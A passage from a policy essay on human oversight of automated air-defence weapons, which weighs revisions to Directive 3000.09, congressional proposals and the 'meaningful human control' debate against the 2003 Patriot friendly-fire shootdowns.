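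Other statements from the administration favour speed. In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Outside the government, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued in its title for updating the existing definitions instead.

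A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth to warn that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians (Gallego, 2026). He asked for answers to six questions by 26 June. The first was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire against US service members involving autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or software that only recommends targets. That is the right scope for the Patriot problem, because a crew can shoot down a friendly aircraft by following a computer's recommendation or by failing to veto an automatic engagement.

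Gallego also asked about enemies who might trick an American weapon into attacking friends or civilians. The United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after such an incident, which would give an enemy a reason to provoke one. The other questions concerned safeguards for civilians in host countries, briefings for allies, and the staff responsible for preventing civilian harm. None of the questions addressed how long an operator should have to intervene.

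### What Congress has required and proposed

Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed about the directive. Its annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act, has added three duties in recent years, which Basumallik and colleagues describe:

- The 2024 act requires a briefing for the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.
- The 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
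- The 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days when the Pentagon waives the directive, with the reason and the expected duration.

Under the first duty, Congress should learn about a revised directive even if the public doesn't. Congress will learn little about weapons like Patriot from the waiver notices, because those weapons are exempt from senior review and so don't need a waiver.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the 2027 act, finished on 10 June 2026. Interest in the subject had grown earlier in the year, when the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic for refusing to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. According to Liang, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements that make it more specific. Weapons would have to allow supervision by human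 operators, with a method of intervention or termination and a fail-safe way to take manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate data for monitoring and record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The bill would legally require the ability to stop a weapon for the systems it covers. That ability is now part of a definition in a policy the Department can rewrite by itself. But Liang's account of the draft mentions no minimum time, so officials would still have to judge how quickly the operator must be able to act.

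The proposed records might have helped after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the battalion's data recorders were reportedly not working. The draft would also create an incident repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Patriot sites that saw false tracks before the invasion of Iraq could have reported them there, though someone would still have had to warn the crews. The repository could also preserve cases that would otherwise leave little trace, such as the one in which Alpha Battery's officers reportedly saved an F/A-18 by waiting.

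DOT&E would have to make sure the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. This may be difficult, since Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A separate provision would have the Pentagon assess how using AI affects essential military skills.

Much of the Senate language follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (U.S. Senate, 2026). That bill would have the Pentagon sort autonomous weapons into two levels by the danger to human life if they failed to work as designed, with little or no risk in the first level and moderate to high risk in the second. Patriot would belong in the second. The Senate draft also uses the idea of "ultimate human responsibility" from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed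 Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the result as essentially a ban on autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgment. How strict such a ban would be depends on the meaning of "appropriate", and the directive has the same problem.

Keeping a person responsible does not by itself give that person more time. The captain of USS Vincennes was responsible for the decision to fire on Flight 655, but that did not correct the false report that the airliner was diving.

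The House version tells the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but lets it decide more of the details. The full House passed this version in July by 216 votes to 212, as Williams reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026).

Senator Roger Wicker reported the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) from committee on 15 June as bill S. 4784, and it was placed on the Senate calendar. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a spending bill from November, still cites it by that number. As of early December, the Senate appears not to have voted on the bill or agreed on a text with the House. The Senate's requirements for supervision and intervention are so far only proposals, and negotiators could replace them with the House's more general instructions.

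### The autumn guidance on drones

Hegseth also issued guidance in the autumn to speed up the purchase and use of weapons against drones. The first version, dated 28 September, targeted delays in safety reviews, radio-frequency permits and approvals to connect systems to military networks. Officials were to treat these delays as operational risks, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026). Some network approvals were to take days or weeks instead of months.

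Hegseth issued a corrected version of the guidance on 5 November. In it, he tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates defences against drones, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Completed legal reviews now go to the Department's general counsel through that task force's legal adviser. Hegseth also removed a sentence about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel. This was probably an administrative change rather than the removal of a safeguard, because the correction took out references to that lawyer's post, according to a footnote. Vincent describes no change to the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09.

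A further memo of 30 November set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes and begin initial operations by October 2027. The memo does not appear to change the reviews either, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

The drone guidance may still affect how well an operator can supervise a weapon. A supervised system that protects a staffed base from drones would usually be exempt from senior review already, since drones are materiel and their attacks can be fast and numerous. That leaves the ordinary safety reviews and tests as the main chance to find out whether the operator can tell a hostile drone from a friendly aircraft in time. Under the new guidance, if a reviewer holds up a request in order to check this, the delay will be recorded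 as a risk.

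## Does a veto of a few seconds count as human judgment?

In a few seconds, an operator can act on a judgment that somebody has already made, but can rarely make a new one. Suppose a commander tells a Patriot crew that two Navy fighters will cross their sector at about half past midnight. If a missile symbol appears on that path at that time, the operator has a reason to press *engage hold* at once. An operator who hasn't heard about the fighters has to work out what the object is from the screen, which may take a minute when only seconds are available.

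Since 2014, governments at United Nations talks in Geneva have argued about how much a person must contribute to an attack by an automated weapon. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the standard in Directive 3000.09. Many other governments and most campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013.

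### The American view: judgment can come first

Meier (2016) gave the American delegation's opening statement, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, at that year's talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Meier said the relationship between people and a weapon extends through its development and use and "is not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target". The delegation therefore preferred to talk about judgment, and thought the term "meaningful human control" was too subjective to be helpful.

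The government's fullest explanation is the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the same talks. Its argument has three steps:

1. The aim is for force to do what commanders and operators intend.
2. People can build their intentions into a weapon beforehand, for example by limiting the area in which it operates or the signals it may attack.
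3. A machine sometimes carries out those intentions better than a person could in the moment.

It can therefore be appropriate for humans to have little involvement at the moment of firing, and the government gave Patriot's defence against incoming missiles as an example. It also cited an Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. The system does not wait for the pilot's consent, because waiting would defeat its purpose.

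The anti-collision system rarely acts against pilots' wishes, because they almost never want to fly into the ground. In 2003, commanders in Iraq wanted Patriot to destroy missiles and spare aircraft, but its computer could not reliably tell the two apart, so it was more likely to act against their wishes.

On the American view, the important judgments in the Tornado case came before the aircraft appeared on the screen. Developers had chosen very broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, commanders had put a battery into action before its communications equipment arrived, and planners had written procedures for returning aircraft without allowing for the batteries' positions and range. Better decisions on these points would probably have saved the Tornado even if the Patriot crew had had no more time. What happened in 2003 therefore fell short of the American standard, which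 counts these earlier decisions as part of the required judgment.

In the F/A-18 case, the view would have required commanders to act on what they knew about false missile tracks. They took one precaution, keeping the launchers on standby, but left the computer in automatic mode, so a single misunderstood order was enough to launch a missile. Semi-automatic mode would have prevented an accidental launch, though the crew might still have fired on purpose.

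The government drew a narrower lesson from the shootdowns. Its 2018 paper cited them as evidence that operators' mistakes often cause such failures, and that crews would make fewer if they were better trained and followed procedures more closely. The British board of inquiry and the Defense Science Board both blamed many other factors, including identification equipment and missing data links. If most of the judgment takes place before an engagement, most of the lessons should concern the people who make decisions at that stage.

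### A standard that shrinks with the time available

The American standard is deliberately flexible. The US government wrote that there is no "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment", because the right level depends on the weapon, the type of warfare and the function. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reported on the 2016 talks, complained that this flexibility left the limits unclear.

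Just Security lists the time available to engage among the factors that determine how much judgment is appropriate. This is reasonable if it means commanders should do more of the thinking beforehand when a target will arrive quickly. But if less time makes less judgment appropriate, designers could cut the time for a veto from fifteen seconds to two and still comply with a requirement for appropriate judgment.

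An older phrase may already have lost its force in this way. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) write that American law has since 1987 barred missile defences from opening fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", but that it does not define such a decision. They quote Hawley's complaint that the requirement can in practice mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". The provision dates from the time of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to stop nuclear missiles, so it may not have been written with a battery like Patriot in mind. The example still suggests that armed forces under pressure to fire quickly will adopt the least demanding reading of an undefined phrase.

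In a later submission to the UN, the United States repeated its earlier view that the law should look at "how human beings are using the weapon and what they expect it to do". The Patriot crews expected to destroy missiles, but they were wrong, and testers had known for years that the computer could misclassify aircraft. A standard based on people's expectations therefore also needs to require good grounds for those expectations.

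### The case for "meaningful human control"

In a joint 2023 review of the directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objected that it doesn't define an "appropriate level" of judgment or specify who decides. They prefer the term "control" because it covers both the judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. An official told them the Pentagon had removed some references to "control" from the directive partly because people kept asking how it differed from judgment.

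Some governments had added words such as "meaningful" or "effective" to emphasise that human control should not be illusory (Human Rights Watch, 2018). Human Rights Watch (2016) defined meaningful human control as control over selecting and engaging targets, and quoted Article 36's view that this includes control over "what or whom they are used against" and the effects. At the 2016 talks, members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) asked governments to keep such control over "every individual attack".

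The Tornado shootdown is a hard case for this position. The Patriot crew probably had to consent to the launch, so a person controlled that individual attack in the ordinary sense. A rule requiring a human decision for each target would not have saved the aircraft.

Campaigners could reply that the crew did not control what they were attacking, because they believed it was a missile. But a soldier who shoots a comrade after mistaking him for an enemy has full control of the rifle. If every mistake about a target counts as a loss of control, no weapon can meet the standard. A workable standard has to specify what the person must know and be able to check, and Bode and Watts's study is useful for this.

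A rule requiring control over every attack would have made more difference in the F/A-18 shootdown. It would have ruled out automatic mode, so the tactical director's order to ready the launchers would have readied them without launching a missile. Echo Battery's crew could then have looked at the track data before deciding whether to fire, though the data might have misled them too.

Human Rights Watch and the clinic want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and regulates the rest. They concede that the directive's exemption for local defence against equipment "may be legitimate". Meier had told the 2016 talks that defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis were not "lethal autonomous weapons" and that the talks concerned future technology. Both sides argued mainly about other weapons,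 although Patriot had already killed three people in ways relevant to the dispute.

### Bode and Watts on the nominal operator

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts think that leaving out air defence was a mistake. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and studied four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They found that engineers had gradually handed tasks to the computer until operators were left with a role that was "minimal" but "impossibly complex". Operators often formally had the final decision but lacked the knowledge, information or time to make it.

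They also argue that this practice sets a standard. If armed forces treat a brief veto as normal in air defence for decades, diplomats may later accept it as "appropriate" for other weapons. The American statements partly support this. In 2016 Meier excluded Patriot from the discussion, and two years later the US government cited it as a case where less human involvement might be right.

Bode and Watts set out three conditions for meaningful control in addition to the ability to abort an attack. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, must understand the situation, and must be able to scrutinise the computer's decision instead of simply trusting it.

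The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions fully. Nobody had told them how loose the missile criteria were, they lacked the wider picture of the air battle, and the missing IFF reply was not independent of the computer's classification. In the F/A-18 case, the soldiers partly met the first condition because they knew that the screens showed false missiles. But they couldn't tell which tracks were false, and the launch came before Echo Battery's crew had scrutinised this one. Enforcing the conditions would have required the army to connect the first battery to its battalion and explain the criteria to its crew, which would probably have saved the Tornado. It would also have given White a better chance, especially if crews could have compared their tracks with those from another kind of sensor.

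The study has two weaknesses. Bode and Watts chose cases in which operators failed, so they can't show how often a crew with the same equipment catches an error, as Alpha Battery's officers reportedly did. They also blame mostly automation, though people seem to have ordered the fatal shot in several of their cases. In January 2020, for example, an Iranian crew operating a Tor-M1 air-defence system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. According to an Iranian commander, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach superiors for permission and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to confuse the two.

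That crew had the same problem as the crew that shot down the Tornado. They had to decide quickly and alone, with no outside source to consult. Bode and Watts's three conditions apply equally to people who consent to a shot and people who can veto one, so they are more useful than a rule about whether a person or the system fires the weapon.

### When consent costs lives

The American view is most persuasive when many missiles arrive together. Suppose twelve approach and the battery has 60 seconds to launch interceptors in time. An officer who takes 10 seconds to approve each shot can engage six of them. If each of the others kills ten people, 60 people die because approval was required. In automatic mode the battery could engage all twelve. Even if it also shot down a two-seat aircraft by mistake, killing both crew, 58 more people would survive. These figures are invented and assume that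 every interceptor hits, but a real attack on a crowded base could easily be worse.

An army that insists on consent in those conditions protects its own aircrew and shields its officers from blame, but it leaves the people under the missiles in greater danger. With only 10 seconds per target, most officers would approve whatever the computer recommended, so their consent would involve little judgment.

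Enthusiasts for military automation make a similar point about future wars. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that human operators will be unable to keep up with the volume of data or the speed of decisions. But it also recommends that the directive cover the software that selects targets, and that the military systematically study where that software fails.

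The argument is sound, but it assumes more missiles arriving at once than Iraq fired in 2003. In the example, requiring consent leads to deaths only when more than six missiles arrive within the minute. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in about 30 days. A crew that was awake and ready could have approved most of those shots individually, with some risk of hesitating and missing one.

A screen can also show an attack that isn't happening, as Echo Battery's apparently did the day after White's death. If the Army had told crews to switch to automatic mode whenever their screens showed a large attack, the battery might have fired on friendly aircraft. The case for automatic fire is strong only if a source other than the battery's own radar, such as a satellite that detects launches, has confirmed the attack.

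### Limiting automatic fire

Commanders can allow automatic fire only against certain targets, in certain sectors or at certain times, a middle position between automatic fire everywhere and consent for every shot. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2016) took this position around the time of the 2016 talks. It wanted limits on autonomy so that a failure would not be catastrophic, but did not ask for people to supervise weapons in real time.

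Limits based on target type are already common. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* explains that American rules of engagement let air defenders respond rapidly to ballistic missiles and treat slower aircraft and cruise missiles differently. This distinction protects an aircraft only if the computer classifies it correctly. The F/A-18 shootdown began with a ballistic missile symbol, so a rule allowing automatic fire only at ballistic missiles would have permitted the shot.

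Limits on place and time protect better against this kind of error, because they depend on where friendly aircraft are and not on how the computer classifies them. A commander could close one sector to friendly flights for an hour and allow automatic fire there. In Iraq, the coalition flew more than 1,300 sorties a day, so few useful sectors can have been free of friendly aircraft for long. Under such limits, Patriot batteries would have spent most of the war in semi-automatic mode. That would have been a small drawback, because there were so few missiles to shoot at.

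Someone still has to know when no friendly aircraft are in the air. People aboard USS Gettysburg came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had landed while two were still flying. If the Navy had allowed automatic fire once the last jet was down, the same mistake could have switched it on too early.

### The argument in 2026

The two sides have barely changed their positions. Governments met in Geneva in March 2026 to prepare recommendations for a review conference that November. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), more than 70 countries supported a binding standard of meaningful human control or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

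Good faith is a poor test of whether a veto counts as human judgment. The Patriot crews acted in good faith, and so, as far as anyone knows, did the people who wrote the missile criteria, yet friendly aircraft were still shot down. "Care" could be a more demanding test if it required commanders to find out whether an operator can recognise a friendly aircraft in the time the weapon allows.

A 2026 article in The Cove, an Australian Army professional forum, compares the competing phrases. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while 42 countries backed meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025. The article calls the American, British and NATO wordings "siblings" because they rest on the same laws of war and differ mainly in the procedures and training they imply. Just Security similarly finds "meaningful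 human control" as ambiguous as the American phrase. Both sides also reject approval given without thought. In its 2018 paper, the US government wrote that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little, if any, judgment.

Much of the recent argument concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped to identify people as targets in Gaza. Journalists at +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that officers had spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation. The Israeli military called the magazine's figures baseless and described Lavender as a database that supports human analysts. The article in The Cove argues that an army needs a defined procedure for approving such recommendations, however long each review takes. Patriot commanders can't change how soon a missile will land, but an army working through a list of people can often take longer over each name, so short reviews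 are much harder to defend.

### Which remedy would have saved the aircraft?

The remedies people propose for a weak veto would have had very different effects in 2003. The judgments in the table are rough and based on the assumption that the battery that shot down the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode and the one that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode.

| Remedy | Would it have saved the Tornado? | Would it have saved the F/A-18? | Main cost |
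|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed 30 seconds of warning | No, the crew already had about a minute | Perhaps, if the track data had revealed the error | Rules out some shots at fast missiles |
| A compulsory wait before firing | Probably, because the computer would probably have changed its label | Perhaps | A real missile may hit first |
| An independent identification check | Probably | Probably, if another kind of sensor had found no missile | Needs working links and some time |
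| No launch without consent | No, the crew apparently consented | Perhaps, but the crew might then have fired on purpose | Missiles get through in a large attack |
| Automatic mode only where no friendly aircraft are flying | No | Perhaps, for the same reason | Needs an accurate record of who is in the air |
| Stricter crew certification | Perhaps | Perhaps, if the director had remembered the mode | Years of training |

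A minimum decision time is the simplest remedy to write into a rule, but by itself it would have helped the least. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had more time than most proposals would guarantee, but no means at hand of using it to check the target. A compulsory wait might have saved the aircraft, but a crew cannot be expected to wait while what looks like a missile flies at them.

The independent check is the only remedy that would probably have saved both aircraft without asking a crew to wait for no stated reason, but it has to use different information. An article in The Cove proposes a "second pair of eyes" rule, under which a second authority approves the riskier strikes recommended by AI within a set maximum delay. On the night White died, the battalion already filled that role, but it was looking at tracks from the same kind of radar. The article also suggests asking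 whether the target is lawful on evidence held "independent of the AI", which would have helped more.

The veto window should last at least as long as the crew needs to complete such a check. If a missile is too fast to allow that, commanders shouldn't count the veto as protection for friendly aircraft, and should either keep those aircraft out of the area or keep automatic fire off.

If a failed link or transponder makes the check unavailable, the default determines whether the battery fires. Holding fire is the better default when there are thousands of friendly flights and few incoming missiles, but firing is better in a large attack confirmed by an outside sensor. Commanders went too far toward holding fire when they responded to the second shootdown by requiring approval from above for every shot.

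Certification supports all of these measures but can't replace them, since no certificate would have given the Tornado's attackers a data link.

*Human Responsibility Retained* recommends a similar mixture for the American standard, with minimum review procedures, software that better explains its decisions, and stricter control of high-risk functions. It warns that the flexible standard may otherwise become "more formal than substantive".

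### Who is responsible when the veto is nominal?

The US government wrote in 2018 that machines are not moral agents, so operators and their commanders remain responsible for how they use a weapon, even when it is automated. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz assess the 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered the directive's revision. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, welcomes the memorandum's emphasis on a human chain of command, but adds that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

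Apparently nobody in the chain of command was punished for either shootdown in 2003. Bode and Watts quote the writer Paul Scharre, who describes the officer who decided to fire on the Tornado as a 22-year-old second lieutenant "fresh out of training". It would have been unfair to blame that officer for believing a missile symbol and a missing reply, as the Army's training encouraged. But the developers and commanders could also blame the crew, who were there to catch the computer's mistakes. Each group had an excuse because it relied on the other as the safeguard.

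Bode and Watts worry about the opposite outcome, in which low-level operators take the blame for design faults. The Army board came close to this when it faulted the tactical director for not stopping missiles that were already in flight. It would be fairer to hold the director responsible for not knowing that the batteries were in automatic mode, since the director had time to find that out before the track appeared.

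The same test applies to the people above the crews. Commanders who chose automatic mode knew that friendly aircraft were flying over the batteries and had days to consider the danger. Officials who accepted the software had years to consider tests showing that it misclassified tracks. Both groups had far more opportunity for judgment than the crews and should carry more of the responsibility. A commander should count a short veto as a safeguard only if exercises with friendly aircraft overhead have shown that crews can use it. Otherwise, the commander who chose the mode should be held responsible for the shot.
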